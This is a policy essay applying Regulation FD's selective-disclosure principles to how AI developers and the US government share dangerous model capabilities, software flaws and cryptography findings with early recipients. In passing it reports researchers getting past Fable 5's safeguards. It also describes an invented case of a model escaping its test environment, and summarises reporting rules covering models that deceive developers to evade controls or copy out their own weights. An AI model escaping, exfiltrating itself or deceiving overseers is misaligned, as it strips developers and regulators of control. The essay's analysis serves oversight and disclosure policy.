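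A leaked list of unpatched flaws would be more dangerous, because nobody can recall it. Anthropic's ledger instead shows a hash for each flaw, which is a code computed from the flaw's description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can confirm that the two match and that the company therefore knew of the flaw by the time it listed the hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check. Developers could use the same method to prove that they had told a government something without revealing what.

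Others may also find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Commey cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading freely downloadable models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The 24-week window in Landolt's calculation is within that range, so attackers might have an equivalent model before it ended. A 90-day window would probably end before attackers had one. Rediscovery is therefore more a reason for short windows and prompt reporting than for having no window.

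A selected list also tends to leave out small defenders. Some still benefit, since a hospital that doesn't use Mythos Preview still receives Mozilla's patches. Anthropic has also offered free scans to open-source projects since October. Neither the patches nor the scans help an organization that has custom software or is in the middle of an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its staff asked commercial AI models to analyze the recorded attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a downloadable model running on their own machines, according to Commey.

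Commey's broader comparison accounts for such defenders, attackers' other sources of capability, and the everyday benefits of open release. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, a head start for chosen defenders gave the best outcome in 31%, while immediately publishing a downloadable model with safeguards did so in 44%. Landolt and colleagues favored a head start far more often, partly because their analysis assumes a single defender who protects everyone. Neither result is the probability that a policy is right, since both depend on ranges the researchers chose. Commey also warns that developers earn money from controlled access whether or not it protects anyone, so they may prefer more of it than the public needs.

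### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in computer processors that could let one program read another's secrets. Researchers at Google told Intel and other chip makers about them in June 2017. The flaws became public in early January 2018, a few days before the planned date, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to the openly developed Linux operating system. Later that month, press reports said Intel had told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government.

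Intel had a reasonable case for a long embargo, because chip makers, operating-system developers and cloud companies, including some of its customers, had to prepare their repairs together. But the head start went largely to companies Intel did business with. Government agencies and smaller cloud companies also had computers to protect, and they learned of the flaws from the news. The customers' governments might also have heard before the US government did, though no public evidence shows that they misused the information. Executive Order 14409 gives the US government a part in choosing trusted partners, which makes it less likely to be left out when AI models are disclosed early.

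### What the argument covers

This argument justifies a head start only if publication would help attackers and if early recipients can use the time to reduce the harm. An unpatched flaw meets both conditions, and so does a working method for defeating a model's safeguards, until the developer blocks it. Access to a model with dangerous cyber abilities also meets them while defenders are still making repairs, but a launch date meets neither.

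Most safety test results do not meet the first condition. Publishing the finding that a model gives bad medical advice, or behaves differently when it detects a test, does not help anyone cause harm, and it helps customers decide how far to trust the model. Developers can usually publish a summary even of results about cyber abilities. Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic published a system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks, on the day it announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview. Anthropic also said that the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, without identifying the flaws that were still unpatched.

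Some partners had by then used the model for several weeks. A developer might defend that silence by arguing that an announcement would prompt attackers to search harder with their existing tools. That argument was weak for Mythos because the March leak had already alerted attackers.

A developer, like a safety institute, can disclose that a safeguard fails without disclosing how to defeat it. It can also disclose an accident without explaining how it happened. In the invented timetable, the public learned of the model's escape 47 days after the government did. If the developer had closed the escape route by the end of March, the need to protect defenders would not have justified the last four weeks of that delay.

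## Choosing early recipients and binding them

Even a head start that protects people can go to the wrong recipients. In 2000 the SEC feared that managers would reward analysts who praised their company and shut out those who criticized it. Regulation FD stopped managers from using important news as a reward, but it still let them choose whom to meet.

### Private meetings after Regulation FD

A listed company may talk to investors in private as long as it reveals nothing material, and executives spend a lot of time doing so. Few companies disclose whom they met, so the meetings are hard to study.

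David Solomon and Eugene Soltes obtained one New York Stock Exchange company's records of every one-on-one meeting between its senior managers and investors. In *What Are We Meeting For?* (2015), they compared these records with changes in investors' holdings of the company's shares. Investors who had met the managers made better-informed trades.

In *Do Investors Benefit from Selective Access to Management?* (2017), Brian Bushee, Michael Jung and Gregory Miller studied investor conferences, where managers give a presentation and often meet selected investors privately. They tracked the size of trades through the day, because large trades usually come from large investors. Trades grew larger during the hours when managers were available in private, and this trading appeared to be profitable.

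Managers may have obeyed the rule throughout. An experienced investor can learn from an executive's tone, or combine a minor detail with other information, as the mosaic principle allows. Investors who get meetings might also have traded well without them. Still, investors kept seeking private meetings after the rule was supposed to have removed important news from them, which suggests that they found the meetings worthwhile.

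Managers also appear to have favored friendly analysts. William Mayew's *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls* (2008) found that analysts who rated a company's shares more favorably were more likely to get to ask a question during its earnings calls. Everyone on the call heard the same answers, but managers had some control over which questions they faced.

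An AI developer can offer more than time with its executives, because its early recipients get a tool that nobody else can use yet. A developer that wants good reviews or large contracts has a strong incentive to choose recipients who have helped it before.

### From the developers' lists to the government's

Until the summer of 2026, American developers chose their own early recipients. Anthropic used Project Glasswing, and OpenAI used Daybreak, a similar group for its cybersecurity model. Both groups often included major business customers, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That looks like the favoritism the SEC disliked, but large customers also run much of the software that most needs protecting. Unless developers give a reason for each choice, outsiders cannot tell whether a company was chosen mainly because it was a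 customer or mainly because its software needed protecting.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the directive that halted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which restricted access by nationality. Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, reports that Anthropic had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic cut off all its customers. A rule like this also limits access within organizations, since an American hospital would have to keep any foreign engineers from using a model that their colleagues could use.

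The directive came after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models, has invested in the company and sells AI models of its own. Nothing suggests that Amazon acted for commercial reasons, but the episode shows how much a recipient's report can harm the developer or a rival.

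Critics questioned whether the finding justified the response. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security startup, organized an open letter against the directive. He told Hendrix that Amazon had got Fable to find individual flaws and write small demonstrations of them, and that other public models would do the same without any trick. He also complained that Anthropic had no written standard to meet. When the aviation regulator grounds a Boeing aircraft, he said, Boeing knows why and what it must do to get the aircraft flying again.

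Stamos said officials might have issued the directive because they panicked over something they did not fully understand, or because they wanted to punish a company they disliked. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). But it is also hard to prove, since the government could have had a real security concern about a company it was quarrelling with.

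The legal basis was uncertain too. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the export-control regulations a strained fit. A Biden-era rule included a classification that would have covered the models themselves, but the Commerce Department's export-control bureau rescinded that rule in May 2025.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Quartz reported roughly 100 approved organizations, and the German broadcaster DW noted that the administration had not explained how it vetted them. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards against abuse of Fable 5's cyber abilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to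 Oversight of AI Systems*. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now deciding who could use the newest models before general release. One source said developers' partner lists would need explicit government approval. CNBC also cited a source as saying that GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approving recipients.

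A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies." The scope of a release presumably includes who gets the model early, so the official and CNBC's sources contradict each other about what happens in practice.

The evidence favors the sources' account of approval. In June, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its GPT-5.6 Sol model at first. The emails about cleared partners that the government withheld from Protect Democracy also support that account. The claim about GOLD EAGLE is weaker because it rests on one unnamed person. Officials could be approving lists under the executive order's separate clause on choosing partners, without involving the clearinghouse.

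GOLD EAGLE also has a selection problem. When it launched, Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that nobody had explained how private companies would join or what would protect the sensitive information they sent. A bank outside the clearinghouse might learn of a flaw later than member banks.

Government approval of early recipients should reduce commercial favoritism, because officials have no sales target for the developer's products, but it makes room for political favoritism. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical in which the administration secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses the Democratic National Committee. The Center, a liberal think tank, offers no evidence that anything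 like this has happened. The same risk would exist with the parties reversed, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to any administration's discretion.

### Who says they are shut out

Smaller developers complain more about not knowing the rules for early access than about not getting it. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026), the 28 signatories call for the framework's release but accept that the government may have to withhold parts of it. They warn that sharing the framework only with the largest companies may "unduly influence market structure" and "enable regulatory capture".

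The signatories are advocacy groups and think tanks, not AI developers, but Nolan found the same worry among smaller and open-source laboratories. The reported exemption for open models spares their makers a review, but some fear it will hurt them because customers may prefer a closed model that the government seems to have approved. Companies working with open models did not know whether they could submit one for review.

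Companies that want to become trusted partners also lack information. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but companies did not know how to qualify. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, calls the list an industrial policy without accountability. A large company that is left off can at least call someone in Washington, but she expects that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate.

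Foreign governments had a different complaint. Anthropic had said in June it would extend Glasswing to organizations in more than 15 countries, and then the directive cut off every foreign user. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that, just after the controls ended, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission hoped to get Mythos through Glasswing and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The article also quotes Omran Sharaf, a foreign ministry official from the United Arab Emirates, who wanted "trusted partners and strategic partners" to help set the controls instead of having them imposed.

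The exclusion was not complete. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 in July, as Nolan's account of its findings shows. In October, though, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Washington has an argument for caution, since each additional government with access is another place from which a model's abilities could leak or be used for espionage. But allies run hospitals and power grids on much the same software as Americans do, and a flaw left unpatched in Frankfurt can let an attacker into a network in Chicago. Excluding allies also has a commercial cost. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the directive may obstruct the administration's own plan to export American AI by strengthening other countries' desire for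 systems they control.

### Rules for choosing

Someone has to choose the early recipients, because each added recipient makes a leak more likely and takes time to vet. There are at least five ways to choose them, and a developer or government can combine these methods.

| Rule | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Applicants can check a refusal against a stated reason | Companies can word their applications to fit, and attackers learn what kind of organization has the model |
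| Need to defend | It matches the justification for a head start | Almost any company can claim the need |
| Number of people protected | It sends scarce places to where a flaw would hurt most people | It favors the largest companies, which often have the best defenses already |
| Open application | It finds defenders whom the developer has never heard of | It is slow, and favors those with staff to fill in forms |
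| Lottery | It leaves no room for favor among qualified applicants | It may pass over an operator on whom millions depend |

An agency can publish its criteria for choosing early recipients without publishing the list of recipients. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, publish "function-based" criteria for trusted partners, which depend on what an organization does. The executive order's examples of operators that should get help, such as rural hospitals, suggest some possible criteria. De Mooy cites a precedent in export controls, where the government has long published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A similar rule for partners might require applicants to maintain software used in hospitals and employ people who can write patches.

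The number of people protected is a better guide if it counts only the protection that early access adds. Suppose a browser maker with 100 million users already has strong defenses, so early access cuts each user's chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point. A company that keeps records on 5 million hospital patients has weaker defenses, and early access cuts each patient's chance of harm by four percentage points. Early access for the browser maker would spare 100,000 people, while early access for the records company would spare 200,000, although the browser has twenty times as many users. In any real case the reductions are guesses, and they could be close to zero for a volunteer project that has no time to act on reports, as was true of many in Glasswing.

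Need alone is therefore not enough to choose early recipients, because some of the organizations that most need early access cannot use the time. A developer can instead give early access to someone who acts for these organizations, such as their software vendor or a public agency that patches their software.

Unlike any other selection rule, a lottery would make it possible to measure whether early access helps. Suppose 300 organizations meet the published criteria and there is room for 100 at first. The developer draws 100 names and admits the other 200 two weeks later. Because only chance separates the groups, comparing how many serious flaws each had patched, or how many break-ins each suffered, would show the effect of the head start. Two weeks may be too short for a difference in break-ins to appear, but a difference in patches should. Nobody has run such a comparison, which is partly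 why people still argue over whether Glasswing protected anyone.

A sensible procedure would admit by name, with stated reasons, the few companies whose software nearly everybody uses, and choose the rest by lottery. It could also put direct competitors in the same wave. If two rival banks both qualify, admitting them together removes most of the commercial advantage one would gain over the other, which matters more than losing one clean comparison between them.

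Whichever rule they choose, developers and officials should write it down before they see the applicants. The government cleared its first partners before it had finished its framework, and officials who write criteria after choosing recipients can tailor the criteria to fit them.

### Holding recipients to terms

Executive Order 14409 sets conditions on the government's access but none on trusted partners' access. Unless the unpublished framework adds some, the partners' obligations depend on their contracts with each developer. Six contract terms matter most, and each tends to fail in its own way.

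Regulation FD relies on promises of confidentiality, which work among a few people who know each other. When 100 organizations have the same information, a leak can seldom be traced, so each recipient has little to fear from breaking its promise. Developers can give each recipient a slightly different copy of a document so that a leaked copy identifies its owner, but this does not catch someone who describes the contents in conversation. A confidentiality term that covers the fact of having access is also too broad, because it prevents the public from learning who had a head start even after the head start has ended.

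A ban on trading has to cover the developer's shares, security companies' shares and bets on launch dates. A bank that joins a program like Glasswing may trade security companies' shares every day. It can separate the engineers who use the model from its traders, but the separation fails if an executive who supervises both groups attends a meeting about the model. Outsiders would struggle to detect the breach, because a bank may sell shares in a security company for many reasons. A stricter contract would require everyone who knows about the model to ask permission before trading in a listed set of companies. A large recipient might then prefer to tell fewer people, which would also be an improvement.

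Banning competitive use is much harder, because defending a product and improving it often involve the same work. A software maker that uses a model to rewrite weak code ends up with code that is faster as well as safer, and its engineers can plan products around what the model does well. The developer also has little reason to enforce the ban unless a partner uses the model to build an AI system that competes with the developer's own. If a partner bank uses the model to overtake a bank that is still waiting for access, the waiting bank is not a party to the contract and usually cannot sue. The best protection for competitors is therefore a short wait for access.

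Access logs record which accounts used a model and when. They are good evidence that someone used the model, but they don't show what that person later told a colleague, and if several people share an account, they may not identify which of them used it. Logs that include the text of every request would contain the recipient's source code and its unrepaired flaws, which the recipient has good reason to hide from the developer and an attacker would want to steal. As a compromise, the developer could keep the names and times while the recipient keeps the requests for an auditor to read if something goes wrong, though this depends on the recipient not deleting them.

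An end date should be the simplest term in an early-access agreement, but it fails if someone can move it, and Glasswing never had one. De Mooy wants the government's review to have a maximum length, after which the model would be released unless officials named a legal power to continue the restriction and gave their reasons. Partners' exclusive access could work the same way, ending on the stated day unless the developer published a reason to extend it. De Mooy says the limited launch of GPT-5.6 left unclear when the time limit began and what would justify an extension. A developer should settle both points before the first recipient signs.

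Access can also end too early. The June directive gave Anthropic's customers no warning. Stamos thought it lucky that Fable had been available for only about a week, because few companies had yet built it into essential systems. He expected serious failures around the world if the government withdrew an established model in the same way. A developer cannot promise that the government won't withdraw its models, but it can promise recipients as much notice as the law allows. It can also advise them to keep a substitute ready, which is especially important for those that rely on a model to defend a hospital network.

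The last term should protect the recipient's freedom to publish what it finds about safety. Confidentiality clauses can easily remove this freedom, and government testers may be ordered not to publish. De Mooy writes that, days after the president signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model assessments. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that outside evaluators need deeper access as models grow more sophisticated. If so, they will have more to report, but also more to lose by offending whoever grants that access.

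A contract can give the developer a fixed period, such as the 90 days customary in software security, to repair a dangerous weakness before the recipient publishes its findings, without letting the developer veto them. It should also state that a recipient may report a serious danger to the authorities immediately. Developers will not always welcome such reports. Amazon's warning cost Anthropic more than two weeks of sales, and Stamos thought the evidence was thin. But a contract that let a developer block a warning like Amazon's would also let it block one that proved right.

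Even a well-written clause leaves testers under pressure to stay silent, because no contract obliges a developer to invite them back. A tester who publishes an embarrassing result may get the next model late, or not at all, and will have trouble proving why. Analysts who advised clients to sell in the 1990s were in the same position. A developer that chooses testers by published criteria, and announces whom it has dropped and why, gives up some of its power to punish critics. It could give up more by letting a safety institute pick some of the testers, provided that the institute can publish its own findings.

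## Telling the public: when, how and how much

Testers who are free to publish usually do so after the developer has announced the model, so the public depends mainly on the developer for news of it. Regulation FD sets two possible deadlines for a company to publish information it has shared privately, and which one applies depends on what the speaker knew.

### The two deadlines

A selective disclosure is intentional if the person making it knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is material and nonpublic. In that case, the company must publish the same information at the same time as the private disclosure, and publishing it even an hour later breaks the rule.

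If the disclosure was unintentional, the company must publish the information promptly, meaning as soon as it reasonably can. The deadline is 24 hours or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. This period begins once a senior official hears about the disclosure and either realizes that it gave away important unpublished news or is reckless in failing to realize it. Senior officials include directors, executive officers, and investor-relations and public-relations officers. The SEC first proposed a flat 24-hour limit, then added the stock exchange's opening to allow for weekends and holidays.

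Suppose the product chief of a listed AI developer is asked an unexpected question at an investor dinner at 6 p.m. on a Friday, and says the next model will be ready in two weeks. She believes, wrongly but not recklessly, that the company has already announced the date. At 8 p.m. the head of investor relations hears about the remark and realizes the date is important and unpublished. The 24 hours end at 8 p.m. on Saturday, but the exchange next opens at 9:30 a.m. on Monday, so the company has until then, 61½ hours after he found out.

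If the same dinner were held on a Tuesday, the outer limit would be 8 p.m. on Wednesday, because the exchange would open that morning, before the 24 hours had passed. The guests could trade all that day before the limit expired, which is why the duty to publish as soon as reasonably possible matters. If the product chief had known that the date was secret and important, neither limit would help, because the company should have published the date by the time she spoke.

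The weekend allowance suits shares, which trade little while the exchange is closed, but not dangerous findings about an AI model, which attackers can exploit over the weekend. Starting the clock when a senior official learns of the disclosure is more useful to a developer, since nobody can publish information they have not heard. But it also gives more time to a company where bad news is slow to reach senior officials. A developer could correct this by starting its own clock when anyone on its safety or security staff learns of the disclosure.

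### Where a company may publish

A company can satisfy Regulation FD by sending the news to the SEC on Form 8-K, which the agency makes public. It can also use a press release that a major news wire carries, or a conference call that anyone may hear, if it gives enough notice of when and how to listen. For planned news such as earnings, the SEC suggested that a company issue a press release with the figures, announce a call, and then hold it in public. On that call, executives can discuss the figures with analysts without worrying that further details will count as selective disclosure.

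The SEC judges whether a company's method of disclosure was reasonably designed to reach the public broadly. If the main wire services routinely ignore a company's press releases, the company may have to do more than issue one. The SEC also said it might be skeptical if a company that normally announces earnings by press release claimed that a last-minute webcast was enough.

In 2000 the SEC did not think that posting news on a company's own website was sufficient public disclosure by itself, though it expected this to change. In its August 2008 guidance, it accepted that a website could be enough. The company has to consider whether investors recognize the site as a place where it publishes news, whether a posting reaches the market generally, and whether investors have had reasonable time to react.

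Social media raised the same problem four years later. On 3 July 2012 Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, wrote on his personal Facebook page that customers had watched more than a billion hours in June. Netflix did not issue a press release or file a Form 8-K. Its shares, which had already been rising that day, went from $70.45 at the time of the post to $81.72 at the close of the next trading day. The SEC investigated but brought no case. In an April 2013 report, it accepted social media as a channel if the company has told investors beforehand which accounts to watch. Without that notice, an executive's personal page is unlikely to qualify, even one with more than 200,000 subscribers, as Hastings's had.

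An AI developer can adopt this part of Regulation FD almost unchanged. It can name one page where safety notices will appear, tell customers and officials to watch it, and date every change to it. Many of the people who need the information will miss it if the developer silently revises a system card after release or puts a warning only in an executive's posts.

### When an early briefing leaks

Regulation FD did not apply to the Claude Mythos leak in March 2026, but the unsecured files behind the leak fit its idea of "nonpublic." A file on an open server is still nonpublic because investors generally do not know it is there. Until a reporter writes about it, whoever finds it has the same advantage as an analyst the company briefed privately.

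Anthropic published its system card for Mythos eleven days after the leak pushed down shares in security companies. A developer can hardly finish such a document within a day of a leak, but it can publish a short notice in that time. The notice should confirm that the model exists, give the number and type of outside organizations that have it and the date they got it, and say when the developer will publish more. It should also correct any error in the leak that could lead people to take the wrong precautions.

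But correcting errors can give away secrets. If a developer denies false rumors and answers "no comment" to true ones, outsiders soon learn that "no comment" means the rumor is true. The Supreme Court noted this problem with merger rumors in *Basic v. Levinson*. The developer therefore needs a fixed practice of always confirming the outline of a briefing and never discussing technical details, whether the rumors about them are right or wrong.

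A leak that stays private needs a response at least as fast as a public one. Suppose an engineer at a partner bank tells the bank's traders when a model will launch. The press hasn't reported it, so the public does not know that it is at a disadvantage. The developer is in the same position as the company after the Friday dinner, and 24 hours is a sensible limit for publishing the date. If the leak contains a working method of attack, the developer should first warn those who can block it, and tell the public only that a leak has occurred.

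### What the law gives governments and the public

Three sets of rules require developers to report to governments, the public or both. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to follow California's law more closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act sets the duties, and developers can sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet them. The table gives the main provisions.

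| Rules | What the government gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; regular summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models | A report on each model by the day of deployment; incidents only in an anonymized yearly summary |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents within 72 hours | The developer's safety framework and reports on its models |
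| EU AI Act and code | Notice within two weeks once a model meets, or will clearly meet, the threshold for systemic risk; a full safety report by release; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A summary of the safety report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |

California comes closest to simultaneous disclosure. The developer must publish its report before or at the same time as it deploys the model, and "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. In the invented timetable, the government's access on 1 March would not count, because the government is testing the model. The partners' access on 31 March probably would, because they use the model to repair their own systems. If so, a large developer would have to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk that day, and the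 invented developer, which waited until 14 April, would be two weeks late. The developer could argue that the exception for evaluation applies, since a partner that repairs its software with a new model is also finding out what the model can do.

European officials may be the first to learn of a new model, because a developer must notify the European Commission when it knows that a training run will cross the threshold, which can be months before release. The Commission publishes a list of the models it classes this way, but the developer does not have to make its notification public.

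The gap between what the government and the public learn is widest for incidents. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its emergency services office will summarize them once a year without identifying developers. If the invented model's escape on 10 March 2027 were reportable, its developer would have to tell the state by 25 March, while the public might read an anonymous line about it around 1 January 2028, more than nine months later. But the escape may not be reportable, because SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count as one. The European code covers more, including a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of the developer's systems. Developers must report that to the EU's AI Office within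 five days, but the code sets no matching deadline for telling the public.

### Publishing the fact of a briefing

California's rule on redaction is a step toward a better arrangement. A developer may cut trade secrets, or details that would endanger security, from what it publishes. But it must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, so readers at least know that something is missing.

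A developer can treat early briefings in the same way. It publishes at once that a briefing took place, who received it, what it concerned and how long the rest will stay private. It withholds only details that would help someone cause harm. For the invented escape, the notice on 12 March could have included three details that would not have helped anyone repeat it: a model had left its test environment two days earlier, the government had been told, and a full account would follow by 28 April.

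An immediate notice is harder to justify when the model's existence is secret. The developer could then wait until it announced the model to publish the dates of its earlier briefings, as a safety institute could after testing an unannounced model. To prove that it had not invented those dates, it could publish a hash of its briefing record every week from the start, including weeks without a briefing, so that a new hash would not reveal that one had taken place. This reason for waiting is much weaker once private companies have the model, because they can profit from the secret.

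The end date is often uncertain too, since nobody knows when a difficult repair will be finished. The developer can still set a date for its next report, and outsiders can hold it to that date even if it can only say that the repair is taking longer.

### The cryptography findings of late 2026

At the end of 2026, AI developers handled two sets of findings about cryptography very differently. Anthropic published one set, on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new standards meant to resist quantum computers. The other set concerns weaknesses in cryptography already in use, and the public still does not know exactly what they are.

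A Claude model produced the lattice results. Anthropic shared them on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose academic and industry cryptographers advise on how to disclose such findings. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), Anthropic also informed the US government before publication. Anthropic published the results on 30 November, the same day CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

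The main result was a quantum attack whose workload grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had expected. CIRG found that at the sizes in use, the attack would take vastly more work than older attacks that are already impractical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with about 300 digits, would be far too few. Publishing the method therefore gave attackers nothing they could use, so there was no reason to hold back the details.

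Unlike the head starts that protect software users, the cryptographers' two-week head start gave experts time to check an alarming claim, so that a sober assessment could appear alongside it. Landymore (2026), in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting” About the End of the Internet*, still describes a panic that lasted until people read far enough to see that nobody could carry out the attack. Anyone could read that far because the results were public.

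Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use", but judged that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The statement did not name the companies or the affected methods. Eight technology companies endorsed the government's advice to move faster to the new standards. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare". Its rarity probably left some readers more alarmed than reassured.

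The table compares what the public could learn about each set of findings by 6 December.

| Question | Lattice results | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew early? | Several CIRG members; the US government | The US government; at least one other company, Cloudflare |
| Since when? | 16 November for the cryptographers | "In recent months" |
| What was affected? | Certain lattice problems | Some cryptography now in use |
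| When did secrecy end? | 30 November | No date given |
| Was the method published? | Yes | No |

The agencies had followed the middle course only in part. They announced that the disclosures had taken place, but said little about the subject and nothing about when they would say more. Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the warning referred to Anthropic's lattice papers. In a separate guide, the NSA told operators of classified systems to remove several encryption methods, some of them common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had weakened them.

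People guessed at the missing details. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the software developer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's list that the secret might be a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", a word that cryptographers also use for attacks too slow to matter in practice. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), other experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

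NIST did little to settle the matter. Its statement of 3 December expressed confidence in the new standards but did not name any algorithm, and Soghoian found no link to it on the agency's home page or news pages. Under the SEC's 2008 test for websites, posting a statement without such links is a poor way to reach the public.

Soghoian also understood that the experts who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke. They needed a fuller official notice that they could repeat. Letting them correct false rumors would not have worked, because if they had denied that RSA, an older encryption method, was affected and then declined to discuss P-256, everyone would have concluded that P-256 was affected.

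Much of that notice appeared on 5 December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the new standards, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

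The public seems to have gained nothing by waiting three days for the sentence about the lattice papers. Nobody repaired the weaknesses between 2 and 5 December, so the sentence would have been no more useful to an attacker on the earlier date. The same is true of the number of companies involved. The case for keeping the exact dates of discovery private is stronger, because they might reveal which generation of AI model could find the weaknesses. The month in which the government first heard would reveal less, and would let outsiders estimate the government's head start.

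Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to* that, even after the joint statement, nobody had identified the affected standards or said whether the findings weakened or defeated them. That difference matters a great deal to a bank deciding whether to replace its systems this month or next year. Soghoian fears that a rushed replacement will cost more than a planned one and knock important systems offline. A notice could reduce that risk by roughly rating the urgency for each type of system without naming the mathematical weakness.

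### Whether notice helps attackers

The most serious objection to the middle course is that knowing an attack exists is useful to attackers. People had searched for weaknesses in these methods for decades. Once attackers learn that someone has found one, they know the search is worth the effort, and if the announcement names the method, they know where to look. A rival laboratory with a strong AI model could set it to work on that method the same day. Announcing that someone has found a flaw in a web browser reveals much less, because everyone assumes that browsers contain flaws.

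This objection justifies vagueness about the affected method, but silence would also have done harm. Replacing encryption takes years, and the NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Defenders could start work at once because the replacement standards already existed. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, which suggests that people who know the details consider the work urgent. They also pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too, so others may find the same weaknesses even without an announcement.

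The case for notice would be weaker if no replacement existed, because defenders could do little with the warning while attackers could start searching immediately. The government and the developers might then reasonably wait until there was something to install, and publish the dates of their briefings afterwards.

### Whether notice moves markets

News of the weaknesses reached the markets. On the evening of 2 December Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on X, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal." In the same post he said he could not give all the details yet (Robinson, *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption*). He also advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to authorize payments, fell from about $59,300 shortly after his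 posts to about $50,900 the next morning (Torpey, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*).

Bitcoin then recovered to about $54,300, regaining roughly two-fifths of the loss. Some of the fall had other causes. Analysts quoted in The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) mentioned a market already nervous about risk and expecting higher interest rates. The official warning and Prince's posts came on the same day, so their effects are hard to separate.

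The risk of a price fall is a weak argument for secrecy. If the news lowers the value of bitcoin, it will do so whenever it comes out, and delay gives people who already know it longer to sell. Someone who held 100 bitcoins and sold at $59,300 instead of $50,900 would have saved $840,000. There is no evidence that anyone briefed did this, but the public does not know how many people could have. Regulation FD would not have stopped them, because bitcoin is not a security of any company that briefed them.

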